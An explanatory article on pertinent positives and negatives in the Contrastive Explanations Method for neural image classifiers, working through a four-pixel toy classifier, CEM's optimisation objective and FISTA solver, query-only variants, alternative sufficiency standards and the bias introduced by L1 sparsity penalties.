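# Pertinent positives: minimal sufficient features for explaining neural image classifiers

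## What a pertinent positive is

In explainable machine learning, a pertinent positive (PP) is a small part of an input that a model, given only that part, assigns to the same class as the whole input. For an image, it is a set of pixels that keeps the same classification when the rest are blanked out. A pertinent negative (PN) is a small addition that would change the input's class, so its absence is part of the explanation. Both terms come from medicine. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applied them to neural networks with the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM), which uses optimisation to find a PP and a PN for a given input.

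Suppose a neural network classifies a picture of a handwritten digit as a 3, and we want to know why. MNIST, the standard dataset for handwritten digit recognition, consists of 28 × 28 pixel images with light strokes on a black background, so the network's input is a list of 784 brightness values. From these it computes a score for each of the ten digits and predicts the digit with the highest score. The scores don't show which strokes mattered, so finding out requires changing the image and seeing how the scores change.

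The simplest change is to remove pixels. Strictly speaking this is impossible, because the network needs 784 numbers and a pixel can't be left empty. "Removing" a pixel therefore means overwriting it with a baseline value, some brightness that stands for "nothing here". On MNIST black is the obvious candidate, since the background is black already (for colour photographs the choice is much harder). The pixels that stay in place form the kept set. A kept set $S$ has baseline sufficiency if the network still gives the original class when every other pixel takes the baseline value:

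$$\arg\max_c f_c(x^S) = \arg\max_c f_c(x), \qquad x^S_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in S, \quad x^S_i = b_i \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $b$ is the baseline and $f_c$ is the score for class $c$. A PP is a small kept set that passes this test. *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations*, a 2020 paper that builds on CEM, defines PPs and PNs for any kind of data by giving every feature its own base value. A PP is made only by deleting from the input, while a PN is made only by adding to it, which means moving a few coordinates further from their base values.

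### A classifier with four pixels

"Small" can mean two things, and the difference is easiest to see in a case that fits on one line. Take a toy classifier with four pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the score

$$s = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - 4x_4 - 2.4$$

The class is A if $s$ is positive and B otherwise. The image to explain is (1, 1, 1, 0), which scores 3.6 and so belongs to class A. Pixel 4 is black in it already, which leaves eight kept sets worth trying:

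| Kept set | Score, all else black | Class |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2.4 | B |
| {3} | −1.4 | B |
| {2} | −0.4 | B |
| {1} | 0.6 | A |
| {2, 3} | 0.6 | A |
| {1, 3} | 1.6 | A |
| {1, 2} | 2.6 | A |
| {1, 2, 3} | 3.6 | A |

Five of these sets are sufficient. Three of them contain pixels they don't need. For instance, {1, 2} is still sufficient without pixel 2. The other two, {1} and {2, 3}, stop being sufficient if any pixel is removed. They are subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside them is sufficient. Only {1} is also minimum, meaning that no sufficient set anywhere has fewer elements. A search that starts from the full image and drops pixels one at a time can end at {2, 3} if it tries dropping pixel 1 first. It cannot then reach {1} by dropping more pixels.

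The literature uses these words inconsistently. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) calls a set with no redundant feature a "sufficient reason" and one with the fewest features a "minimal sufficient reason", so its "minimal" means what "minimum" means in the toy example. It also shows two different sufficient reasons for a single MNIST digit, so an image with more than four pixels can also have more than one answer.

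Dhurandhar and colleagues at one point describe their PPs as "necessary and sufficient" for the class. A PP is sufficient against the baseline, but pixel 1 in the toy image is not necessary, because pixels 2 and 3 still produce the same decision, at 0.6, when it is blacked out. A PP shows one way the image could have been assigned its class, and there may be others that share no pixel with it.

The PN of the toy image is pixel 4. With the other three pixels unchanged, the score is $3.6 - 4x_4$, which stops being positive once pixel 4 reaches 0.9. The full CEM-style explanation is that the image is an A because pixel 1 is bright and pixel 4 is not.

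Every classifier assigns the all-black image to some class, and for any image of that class the smallest sufficient set is empty, because blacking out every pixel leaves the class unchanged. Here that class is B, so the image (0, 1, 0, 0), which scores −0.4 and is therefore a B, has an empty PP. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, argue that such a PP gives the user very little information, and suggest giving only the PN or forcing some features to stay on. The PN is informative in this example, since brightening pixel 1 to just over 0.13 changes the class to A.

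### Why a heat map is something else

Most explanations of image classifiers are heat maps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributed to the score. Dhurandhar and colleagues compared CEM with two heat-map methods on MNIST. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image and colours superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels that it keeps or removes as a unit. The pixels LRP marked as positive mostly matched the PPs, while LIME marked most of each digit, which the team attributed to its use of superpixels.

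A PP and a heat map can look much alike, but they give different information. For the toy image, a natural heat map is weight times brightness, which gives 3, 2, 1 and 0. These values rank the pixels correctly but don't show whether the top one is enough by itself. If the constant in the score were −3.4 instead of −2.4, the heat map would be identical and the image would still be an A, now at 2.6. But pixel 1 alone would score −0.4 and fail, as would {2, 3}, and the subset-minimal sets would be {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Two classifiers with the same heat map can therefore have different PPs, because sufficiency depends on the threshold, which the heat map doesn't show.

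Conversely, a PP is not necessarily a list of the most important pixels. {2, 3} is a valid PP of the original toy image, but it omits the pixel with the largest weight.

### From the ward to the network

Doctors used the terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" long before they were applied to neural networks. UMass Medical School teaches students to include pertinent positives in a patient's history. These are symptoms, risk factors or risk behaviours that the patient has and that are associated with possible causes of the complaint. Pertinent negatives are the ones the patient lacks. Doctors report both to distinguish between possible diagnoses. In *Ten Practical Tips for a Successful Presentation* (2025), Matsuo, Okhuysen and Barnett advise trainees to mention key absent findings so that listeners can rank the possibilities. In *Using the Chief Complaint Driven Medical History*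 (2020), Nierenberg, Jennings and Nair review research on clinical reasoning that similarly suggests experts look for the few findings that distinguish competing diagnoses.

Dhurandhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a patient who has a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills. The diagnosis will most likely be flu rather than pneumonia. Cough, cold and fever are the pertinent positives (PPs), and sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives (PNs). From this example they derive definitions stricter than ordinary medical usage. A PP is a factor whose presence is minimally sufficient for the classification, and a PN is a factor whose absence is necessary for it.

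In medicine, a pertinent positive does not have to be sufficient for a diagnosis. Loyola University Chicago's *Pertinent Positives and Negatives*, an exercise sheet for medical students, sorts the findings in a case of chest pain under each candidate diagnosis. Under acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart), the positives include pain behind the breastbone and a family history of heart disease, which are not enough to establish the diagnosis. The negatives include the absence of sweating, which makes that diagnosis less likely. In CEM, by contrast, a PN always supports the class that the network chose.

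The flu example doesn't quite fit the strict definition either. As the CEM paper itself points out, cough, cold and fever could equally mean pneumonia, so by themselves they are not sufficient for flu. How can they be a PP? The answer lies in what happens to the other features. If a classifier receives a record with only those three symptoms switched on, then sputum and chills are switched off, and for the classifier "off" means "absent". The baseline has quietly supplied the two negative findings. Exactly the same happens in the toy example, where {1} earns class A only because the pixels outside it are black, pixel 4 included. Baseline sufficiency is always sufficiency together with a particular set of absences. (A stricter notion, robust sufficiency, requires the class to hold for every allowed value of the other pixels.)

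### Why 3 rather than 5?

The C in CEM stands for "contrastive", a word with a history in philosophy. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from the social sciences and concluded that people ask why P happened instead of some Q, not simply why P happened. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil, and held that a good answer cites something that made the difference between the two. Whether a cause explains the fact therefore depends on the foil. In an example from Lipton's *Making a Difference*, a runner named Johnson wins a race after taking steroids. The steroids explain why Johnson won rather than a rival who took none, but not why Johnson won rather than another runner who took them too.

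A PN fits this account well. In the CEM paper's first example, the network classifies a digit as a 3, and the PN is a short horizontal line near the top that would turn it into a 5. The original and altered images differ only in that line, so the line makes the difference between 3 and 5.

A PP fits less well because it is a sufficient condition, and Lipton argued that a sufficient condition for the fact may leave the contrast unexplained. For example, a full derivation of why the mercury in a thermometer rose will show why it rose rather than fell, but probably not why it rose rather than breaking the glass, since the derivation assumes that the glass holds. Similarly, the strokes kept in a PP for the digit 3 must be enough for the classifier to score 3 above all nine other digits, including 5, but the PP doesn't show which strokes count against the 5 and which against the 8.

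A pertinent positive is still contrastive in a weak sense. The implicit foil is "anything other than a 3", which Lipton called a global contrast, and a comparison with a blank image supports it. In the toy case, the black image is classified as B, and restoring pixel 1 changes the class to A, so pixel 1 does make a difference. But that difference is relative to a blank image, which people who ask why an image was classified as a 3 seldom have in mind.

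PNs have a difficulty of their own, which is deciding which of countless absences explain an outcome. In *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012) give the example of milk that went off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. The Queen did not put it back either, and the milk would have kept if she had, yet nobody accepts her omission as the explanation. They argue that the contrast set up by the question determines which absences explain the outcome. An image of a 3 likewise lacks an enormous number of strokes, many of which would change its class if added. CEM looks for the smallest addition that changes the class, and so also picks the foil. When Dhurandhar and colleagues applied it to company invoices that a network had sorted into low, medium and high risk, the PN for one medium-risk invoice pointed towards high risk, because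 that class was nearer. A vendor who wanted to know why the invoice was not rated low-risk would instead have learned why it was not rated high-risk. Artelt and Hammer include the target class explicitly in the problem, which lets the person asking choose the foil.

This issue is not visible in the toy classifier because B is the only class that A can contrast with. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes more generally that explaining the difference between two outcomes and finding a small change that leads to another outcome are distinct tasks when there are many classes, but are hard to tell apart when there are only two.

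Formal work on explanation uses "contrastive" in another sense. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can flip the prediction. Changing a set can flip the prediction exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient. If blacking out is the only change allowed, {1, 2} is such a set for the toy image, because only pixel 3 remains, at −1.4. The set contains one pixel from each of the two subset-minimal PPs, which is necessary because leaving either PP intact would preserve the class. It is not a PN in CEM's sense, because its pixels are already in the image and CEM's PNs only add to the image.

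Reporting a PP without its PN probably loses more for some classes than for others. Dhurandhar and colleagues expect PNs to matter most when the classes are similar, such as flu and pneumonia. For classes as different as a microwave and an airplane, they suggest that the PP is likely to be enough and that there would be so many possible PNs that they would overwhelm the user.

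## The demand for the same decision, and how the search runs

With four pixels we could try every kept set. A handwritten digit with 100 bright pixels has $2^{100}$ of them, so CEM doesn't go through sets at all. Dhurandhar and colleagues instead let the brightness of each pixel vary continuously and look for the image $\delta$ that minimises

$$c \cdot f_\kappa(\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\|\delta - \mathrm{AE}(\delta)\|_2^2, \qquad \delta \in \mathcal{X} \cap x_0$$

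$$f_\kappa(\delta) = \max\Big\{\max_{i \neq t_0}[\mathrm{Pred}(\delta)]_i - [\mathrm{Pred}(\delta)]_{t_0},\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, $t_0$ is its class, and $\mathrm{Pred}(\delta)$ is the network's list of class scores for $\delta$.

The hinge loss $f_\kappa$ expresses the requirement that the network make the same decision. It is the highest score among the other classes minus the original class's score, so it is positive while another class scores highest and falls as the original class takes the lead. Once that lead reaches the margin $\kappa$, increasing it further doesn't reduce the loss. The weight $c$ sets how much the hinge loss counts relative to the other terms, which favour a smaller or more natural image.

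The L1 norm adds up the brightness in $\delta$, and β times that sum is the sparsity penalty. The squared L2 norm adds up the squares, so it penalizes one bright pixel more than several faint ones with the same total. The last term is optional and uses an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress and rebuild images. A large gap between $\delta$ and its rebuilt version suggests that $\delta$ doesn't look like the training images. On MNIST the team ran the search without this term (γ = 0) and with it (γ = 100).

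### δ is the part that stays

In the PP objective, δ is the part of the image that is kept. The formula feeds δ alone into the network, and the penalties on its size penalize how much of the image stays. The notation is easy to misread because in most work on neural networks δ is a small change to an input. The CEM paper introduces it that way, with $x_0 + \delta$ as the modified image, which is right for PNs. But the paper keeps the same vocabulary for PPs and calls δ a perturbation that one removes from $x_0$. Anyone who takes δ for the deleted part will read the objective backwards, as a demand to delete as little as possible.

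The code of Alibi, an explanation library from the company Seldon, shows that the classifier is run on δ itself. Alibi's version of CEM extends the original implementation. In Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cem*, the program stores the original image and a remainder, subtracts the remainder from the original, and classifies the difference. That difference is δ, which the program returns to the user as the PP.

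The condition $\delta \in \mathcal{X} \cap x_0$ confines δ to what the image already contains. Each pixel may lie anywhere between its baseline value and its original brightness, so the search can dim a stroke but can't draw a new one. This is the main difference from the technique that CEM grew out of. An adversarial attack looks for a small change that makes a network misclassify an image, and it may brighten some pixels while darkening others. Dhurandhar and colleagues took over that machinery, allowed only deletions for PPs, and turned the goal round so that the class has to survive. (Alibi's code still calls the hinge term the "attack loss".)

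### How large a lead κ demands

With κ = 0, the hinge loss reaches its minimum as soon as the original class ties the highest-scoring other class, even if its probability is low. For example, a kept image passes if a ten-class network gives it 10.9% for "3" and 9.9% for each of the other nine digits.

A larger κ raises the bar, but by how much depends on the kind of score. For MNIST the CEM team used logits, the raw scores that a network's final step (the softmax) turns into probabilities. A lead of κ in logits makes the top class $e^\kappa$ times as probable as the runner-up. In the worst case all nine rivals are tied just behind it, which gives

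$$p_{\min} = \frac{e^\kappa}{e^\kappa + 9}$$

This is 10% for κ = 0 and 21% for κ = 0.9. A κ of about 2.2 guarantees 50%, and a κ of about 4.4 guarantees 90%.

Alibi measures the lead in probabilities instead, according to Seldon's documentation page *CEM*. A lead of 0.9 then requires the top class to have a probability of at least 91%, since the other classes share the rest. So κ = 0.9 is a much stricter requirement in Alibi than in the other implementation, and a reported value is hard to interpret without the scale. The CEM paper's list of solver settings doesn't include κ. Seldon sets it to 0 in its examples and describes this as similar to the original paper.

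In the toy classifier, let class B always score 0, so that class A's lead is the score $s$. Raising κ from 0 to 1 then changes the subset-minimal answers to {1, 2} and {1, 3}, as lowering the constant by 1 did earlier. But raising κ changes only the standard for "same decision" and leaves the classifier as it was.

The paper's test for success is also slightly inconsistent with its loss. As written, the hinge loss has a minimum of −κ, but the solver counts an attempt as successful when the loss reaches 0. For a positive κ, a loss of 0 means only that the original class ties with the highest-scoring other class. Alibi's code adds κ to the difference and cuts the result off at 0, so 0 means the original class has the full margin. The two versions differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradients.

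### The solver, one step at a time

Ordinary gradient descent handles the L1 norm badly. The norm has a kink at zero, and pixels that ought to be exactly zero tend to hover around it instead. CEM therefore uses FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which treats the L1 norm separately from the rest of the objective. Write $g$ for everything except the L1 term. The search starts from δ = 0, with nothing kept, and repeats

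$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big\{S_\beta\big(y^{(k)} - \alpha_k \nabla g(y^{(k)})\big)\big\}$$

$$y^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big\{\delta^{(k+1)} + \tfrac{k}{k+3}\big(\delta^{(k+1)} - \delta^{(k)}\big)\big\}$$

Each pass has four parts:

1. **Gradient step.** Move every pixel a little in the direction that lowers $g$. The step size $\alpha_k$ starts at 0.01 and shrinks over time.
2. **Soft threshold**, $S_\beta$. Pull every value towards zero by β, and set it to exactly zero if it was within β already. With β = 0.1, a value of 0.35 becomes 0.25, while 0.08 becomes 0.
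3. **Projection**, $\Pi$. Move any pixel outside its permitted range back into it.
4. **Momentum.** Continue some way in the direction of the last move, and take the next gradient at that point, $y$.

The toy image (1, 1, 1, 0) illustrates this with κ = 0, β = 0.1, $c$ = 10 and a constant step size of 0.01. While class B has the highest score, the gradient of the hinge term is −10 times the weights (3, 2, 1, −4), so the first gradient step moves the pixels from zero to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.4.

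| Pass | After the gradient step | After the soft threshold | After projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, −0.40 | 0.20, 0.10, 0, −0.30 | 0.20, 0.10, 0, 0 | −1.60 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, −0.40 | 0.40, 0.20, 0, −0.30 | 0.40, 0.20, 0, 0 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 0.74, 0.42, 0.10, −0.40 | 0.64, 0.32, 0, −0.30 | 0.64, 0.32, 0, 0 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.72, 0.36, 0, 0 | 0.62, 0.26, 0, 0 | 0.62, 0.26, 0, 0 | −0.03 |

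Pixel 3 never gets past the threshold, and projection holds pixel 4 at zero because it is black in the image. On the third pass the score turns positive, so the classifier puts the resulting image in class A. This image is a dimmed copy of pixels 1 and 2, so it isn't any of the eight kept sets from before.

On the fourth pass the class is lost again. Momentum has carried $y$ to a point where class A leads, so the gradient of the hinge loss is zero there. Only the penalties still act, and they shrink both pixels until the score drops below zero. The search can go back and forth across the decision boundary like this for a long time, so its last image may well fail the class requirement. CEM therefore considers all the images it has passed through and, among those that meet the requirement, returns the one with the smallest $\beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$. The autoencoder term influences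 the search but not this final choice.

CEM selects PPs only from images that the classifier already assigns to the original class, so every PP it returns keeps that class by construction. Dhurandhar and colleagues report that their PPs did so in 100% of cases on all three datasets. This result shows that the search always found an eligible image, but it isn't independent evidence that the explanations are good.

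### Finding a value for c

If $c$ is too small, the loss is lowest for an empty image of the wrong class. If it is very large, the penalties have little effect. CEM therefore tries nine values of $c$, with 1,000 iterations for each. It starts at 0.1 and multiplies $c$ by ten after every round in which no image passes. After a success, it uses averaging to move back towards smaller values. Alibi's code implements this as a bisection. It stores the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked, then tries their midpoint.

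In practice $c$ not only balances the terms but also affects which pixels can enter the search, because of a detail in the soft threshold. Standard FISTA shrinks each value by the step size times β, which here would be 0.001. The CEM formula and Alibi's code both shrink it by β itself, which is 0.1, a hundred times as much at the start. A pixel at zero can therefore change only if a single gradient step carries it past 0.1, and with a step size of 0.01 that takes a gradient steeper than 10. In the toy case, $c$ must be above 3.3 for pixel 1, 5 for pixel 2 and 10 for pixel 3, so the first two rounds, with $c$ at 0.1 and 1, would never leave the empty image.

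The same behaviour seems to show up in a real run. AIX360 is IBM's toolkit of explanation methods, and the tutorial AIX360's *CEM MNIST* prints a log of a PP search for a handwritten 3, with κ = 0.9, β = 0.1 and the autoencoder switched on. It starts at $c$ = 10 rather than 0.1. The log has two snapshots per round:

| Round | $c$ | $\Vert\delta\Vert_1$ at iteration 500 | Score for 3 | Best rival |
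|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −0.10 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 100 | 27.4 | 10.49 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 55 | 0 | −0.10 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 77.5 | 0 | −0.10 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 88.75 | 24.1 | 8.30 | 3.72 |
| 6 | 83.1 | 24.4 | 8.13 | 4.70 |
| 7 | 80.3 | 26.8 | 9.38 | 2.31 |
| 8 | 78.9 | 23.6 | 6.94 | 5.52 |
| 9 | 78.2 | 28.4 | 9.91 | 1.68 |

At $c = 77.5$ the image is still empty after 500 iterations, while at 78.2 it contains a large part of the digit. This abrupt change is what one would expect if the first pixel needs a minimum gradient to appear, though the autoencoder also contributes to the gradient, so it doesn't depend on $c$ alone. Image size doesn't fall steadily with $c$ either. Halfway through its round, the smallest successful value of $c$ had the largest image, which is a good reason to choose among all the rounds instead of just taking the last.

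The network's highest scores for the resulting PP were 4.93 for 3, 1.25 for 9 and 1.19 for 5. This gives 3 a probability of about 93%, compared with 99% for the full image. The tutorial uses this digit because it also resembles a 5, and 5 was the runner-up on the full image, scoring 14.44 against 19.40 for 3. The hinge loss compares the original class only with the highest-scoring other class at each step, so it doesn't require a PP to preserve the contrast between 3 and 5.

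### When the network only answers queries

The gradient step needs access to the model's internals. A bank's credit model behind a web service doesn't give that access, and a decision tree has no useful gradient because its output is flat between sudden jumps. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) adapted CEM to such cases with a method called MACEM, which needs only the class probabilities that the model returns for an input.

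The objective is nearly the same, but here δ is a change to the input, and $x_0 + \delta$ is what remains. The penalties measure how far $x_0 + \delta$ is from a vector of baseline values, and no feature may end up further from its baseline value than it was in $x_0$. An optional term that favours probable inputs replaces the autoencoder.

To estimate a gradient, MACEM picks $q$ random directions $u_j$, moves a tiny distance μ along each of them, and records how much the function $f$ changes:

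$$\hat\nabla f(x) = \frac{d}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{f(x + \mu u_j) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_j$$

where $d$ is the number of features. Directions that raise $f$ count positively and directions that lower it count negatively, so on average the sum points uphill. FISTA then runs as before. The team used 50 directions per step and 100 steps, or roughly 5,000 queries for one run.

MACEM would probably need far more queries, or a coarser unit than the pixel, to work on photographs. Its tests used five tabular datasets, with decision trees and random forests as the models. The paper gives a bound on the estimate's mean squared error, and the leading part of that bound grows as $(q + d)/q$. With 50 directions, that ratio is 1.4 for a credit dataset with 20 features, about 17 for an MNIST digit, and about 3,000 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. The bound is at best a rough guide, because it assumes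 a smooth function, which a decision tree is not. MACEM did return valid PPs on a dataset of smells with 4,869 features, where the ratio is nearly 100.

Alibi has a simpler fallback that estimates the gradient by nudging each feature up and down in turn. Each gradient for an MNIST digit requires classifying 1,568 altered images.

### Other standards for "the same decision"

CEM tests whether the retained features alone give the same top class as the full image, by a margin. Other work on sufficient pixel sets uses different tests, and the choice of test can matter as much as the search algorithm.

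One option is a fixed probability threshold, where a kept set passes if the network gives the original class a probability of at least, say, 0.9. Any threshold above 0.5 guarantees that the original class ranks first. But an image that the network classified with probability 0.6 may have no sufficient set, because even the full image falls below a threshold of 0.9.

A relative threshold avoids that problem. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) look for a minimal set of superpixels that keeps the score above 90% of the original when the rest of the image is blurred. The full image always passes this test, even if the network was unsure.

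But a relative threshold can accept a set whose top class is different. Suppose a network gives a photograph 40% for "dog", 35% for "wolf" and 25% for "fox". A kept set with 37% for "dog" and 55% for "wolf" passes the 90% threshold, since 90% of 40% is 36%, but the network would classify it as a wolf. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) raise this objection to earlier work that used such thresholds. They point out that the user can set the threshold arbitrarily low, and that the class might then rank almost anywhere. Their tool, ReX, accepts a pixel set only if its top class is the same as the whole image's.

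The objection is correct, but at 90% it can only affect images the network is less certain about. If the network gave its top class more than about 56% on the full image, then 90% of that is more than half, and no other class can be on top. The top-class rule has the opposite weakness. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their sets sometimes have very low confidence, and they leave open whether the results lose credibility below some level. They worked with ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so in principle a set could pass with barely more than 0.1%.

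The most demanding standard is to match the confidence as well as the label. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, train a small network to produce a mask for each image. One part of its loss, the cross-entropy, rewards a high probability for the original label. Another, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises any difference between the full image's probabilities and the masked image's. (Further terms match the classifier's internal activations and keep the mask small.)

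The confidence nevertheless rises in their examples. A dog photograph goes from 0.26 to 0.53 with about 5% of its pixels left, which Suhail and colleagues put down to the removal of irrelevant background. The loss itself offers another explanation. Cross-entropy is lowest when the label has probability 1, whereas the KL term is lowest at the original probability $p$, so the two pull in different directions. With weights $a$ on cross-entropy and $b$ on KL, the best compromise between them is

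$$q = \frac{a + bp}{a + b}$$

For a photograph of zucchini, the weights were 16 and 5 and the original probability was 0.59. The formula gives 0.90, and the reported value is 0.89. For a window shade, which started at 0.22, the formula gives 0.82 and the reported value is 0.78. The fit isn't always this close, because the other terms also matter. For some apples, the formula gives 0.95 and the reported value is 0.62. But with weights like these, the objective favours a decision that is more confident than the original over one that is equally confident.

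The toy image shows how much these standards can differ. Converting its scores to probabilities gives 97% for the full image, 93% for {1, 2}, 83% for {1, 3}, and 65% for each of {1} and {2, 3}.

| Standard | Subset-minimal kept sets |
|---|---|
| Same top class, κ = 0 | {1} and {2, 3} |
| Same top class, κ = 1 | {1, 2} and {1, 3} |
| Probability of at least 0.9 | {1, 2} |
| At least 90% of the original probability | {1, 2} |
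| Same class, probability within 0.01 of the original | {1, 2, 3} |

None of these standards is correct in general. The pixels that are enough for a class to win may not be enough for the network to be as sure as it is on the full image, and a PP with κ = 0 identifies only the former.

### Sufficient, but is it necessary?

The toy image was a counterexample to Dhurandhar and colleagues' claim that PPs are "necessary and sufficient". Such cases arise because every term in the objective is a function of δ. The search never runs the network on $x_0 - \delta$, the image with the PP removed, so it cannot test whether the network would still predict the same class without the PP.

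A PP's pixels can be necessary in a weaker sense, called subset-minimality. The penalties push towards this but don't guarantee it, because the hinge loss of a neural network isn't convex and the solver may stop at an image with some unneeded pixels.

These two senses are easy to confuse. AIX360's *CEM MAF CelebA*, a tutorial for a later version of the method that handles face photographs, describes a PP as a minimal set of features such that the classification would change if any one of them were missing from the sample. For the toy image, {2, 3} is a subset-minimal PP. Removing pixel 2 from the PP loses the class, but removing it from the sample leaves pixels 1 and 3, which still score 1.6, comfortably class A.

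One could enforce necessity by taking the hinge loss that CEM already uses for PNs, which rewards a change of class, and applying it to $x_0 - \delta$ alongside the other PP terms. This would change the answers. In the toy example, {1} and {2, 3} would no longer qualify, because removing either one leaves the other, which is sufficient to keep the class. The smallest sets that are sufficient by themselves and whose removal also changes the class are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, each one pixel larger than the PP {1}.

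## What the sparsity penalty does to the answer

A PP should contain as few pixels as possible, so the natural penalty is the number of non-zero entries in δ, written as the L0 norm $\|\delta\|_0$. CEM instead uses the L1 norm, which adds up the brightness of those pixels. The two norms would be equal if every pixel were either fully on or fully off, but they differ on real images, and the difference affects which pixels CEM keeps and how bright they end up.

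### Why CEM doesn't count pixels

Gradients are of little use for minimising the number of nonzero pixels. Dimming a pixel from 0.8 to 0.1 leaves this count unchanged, and the count drops by one only when the pixel reaches zero. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which pixel to remove. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains that this count, called the L0 norm, is also non-convex, and that problems involving it are generally NP-hard, so no known method solves all of them quickly. The L1 norm is convex and has a steady slope, and penalising it still tends to set many entries to exactly zero.

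To see what the replacement costs, take the toy classifier again and make sufficiency a strict requirement instead of a term weighted by $c$. With L1 alone and κ = 0, the problem for the image (1, 1, 1, 0) is

$$\min\; \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 3\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 + \delta_3 \geq 2.4, \quad 0 \leq \delta_i \leq 1$$

Pixel 4 stays at zero, as before. One unit of brightness adds 3 to the score at pixel 1, 2 at pixel 2 and 1 at pixel 3, so the solution with the smallest L1 penalty uses only pixel 1. The answer is (0.8, 0, 0, 0), though strictly the first value must be slightly above 0.8, because a score of exactly zero counts as class B. The penalty selects the right set, {1}, but dims the pixel by a fifth, which lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.

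The same thing happens with any classifier whose scores change continuously with brightness. If a kept image scores higher than it needs to, dimming one of its pixels slightly lowers the penalty without changing the class. The image with the lowest penalty that keeps the class therefore lies on the decision boundary, unless it is empty. Raising κ moves the boundary but doesn't stop the dimming. With κ = 1, the toy answer is (1, 0.2, 0, 0), which scores exactly 1. Pixel 1 is at full brightness only because it can't go any higher, and pixel 2, at low brightness, supplies the rest of the score. The same two pixels at their original brightness score 2.6.

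A picture that only highlights the kept pixels doesn't show how much the penalty dimmed them, so viewers will assume that those pixels are enough for the class at their original brightness. This is true for a linear classifier but can be false for a neural network. Suppose a classifier has two pixels and the score $4x_1(1 - x_1) + x_2 - 0.9$. The image (1, 1) scores 0.1 and belongs to class A. The sufficient image with the smallest penalty is about (0.34, 0), but pixel 1 alone at its original brightness scores −0.9, which is class B.

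L1 can also keep more pixels than necessary. Suppose pixel 1 of the toy image is nearly black, so that the image is (0.1, 1, 1, 0). Pixels 2 and 3 alone are enough, with a score of 0.6. But pixel 1 adds the most score per unit of brightness, so minimizing L1 keeps it in full and gives (0.1, 1, 0.1, 0). This answer keeps all three pixels at a total brightness of 1.2, while an answer that uses only pixels 2 and 3 needs at least 1.4.

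One fix is to multiply each pixel by a mask value between 0 and 1 and penalise the sum of the mask values. Keeping a faint pixel then adds as much to the penalty as keeping a bright one. The solution with the lowest penalty here is the mask (0, 1, 0.4, 0), which keeps the correct two pixels but still dims pixel 3.

### The squared term favours larger sets

CEM penalises the squared L2 norm as well as the L1 norm, a combination called the "elastic net". Chen, Sharma and colleagues used it for adversarial attacks in *EAD* (2017), a year before CEM. They note that it can select a whole group of highly correlated features, which L1 alone tends not to do. That seems sensible for images, where the pixels of one stroke usually go together, but it also works against keeping the set small.

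In the toy case, the thing to minimise is now $\beta(\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3) + \delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \delta_3^2$ under the same constraint. At the optimum, each pixel with weight $w_i$ has the brightness

$$\delta_i = \max\Big\{0,\; \frac{\lambda w_i - \beta}{2}\Big\}$$

where λ is the same for all pixels and is just large enough for the score to reach zero. A pixel drops out when $\lambda w_i$ is no more than β, so the pixel with the smallest weight goes first.

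| β | Pixels 1, 2 and 3 | Pixels kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51, 0.34, 0.17 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.53, 0.34, 0.14 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.60, 0.30, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.71, 0.14, 0 | 2 |
| 3.2 or more | 0.80, 0, 0 | 1 |

The answer keeps three pixels when β is below 0.6 and two when β is from 0.6 up to 3.2. At β = 0.1, the value Dhurandhar and colleagues used, the "small part" of the toy image is the whole image at lower brightness. The total penalty is 0.51 for the three dim pixels and would be 0.72 for pixel 1 alone.

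CEM's actual answers can be sparser than this because its solver uses an oversized soft threshold, equivalent to a β of at least 10 in the calculation above.

### Choose the features first, then restore them

Statisticians have long known about this side effect of L1. The lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients, selects a few variables but also shrinks their coefficients towards zero. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) describes a two-stage correction, the relaxed lasso, which uses the lasso to choose the variables and then undoes some or all of the shrinkage. The same bias occurs in sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal activity using a few active features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty systematically underestimate how strongly each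 feature is present.

Shrinkage can help in regression because the true coefficients are unknown, and estimates that are slightly too small can be less sensitive to noise. This benefit doesn't apply to a PP, because the original brightness of every pixel is known exactly.

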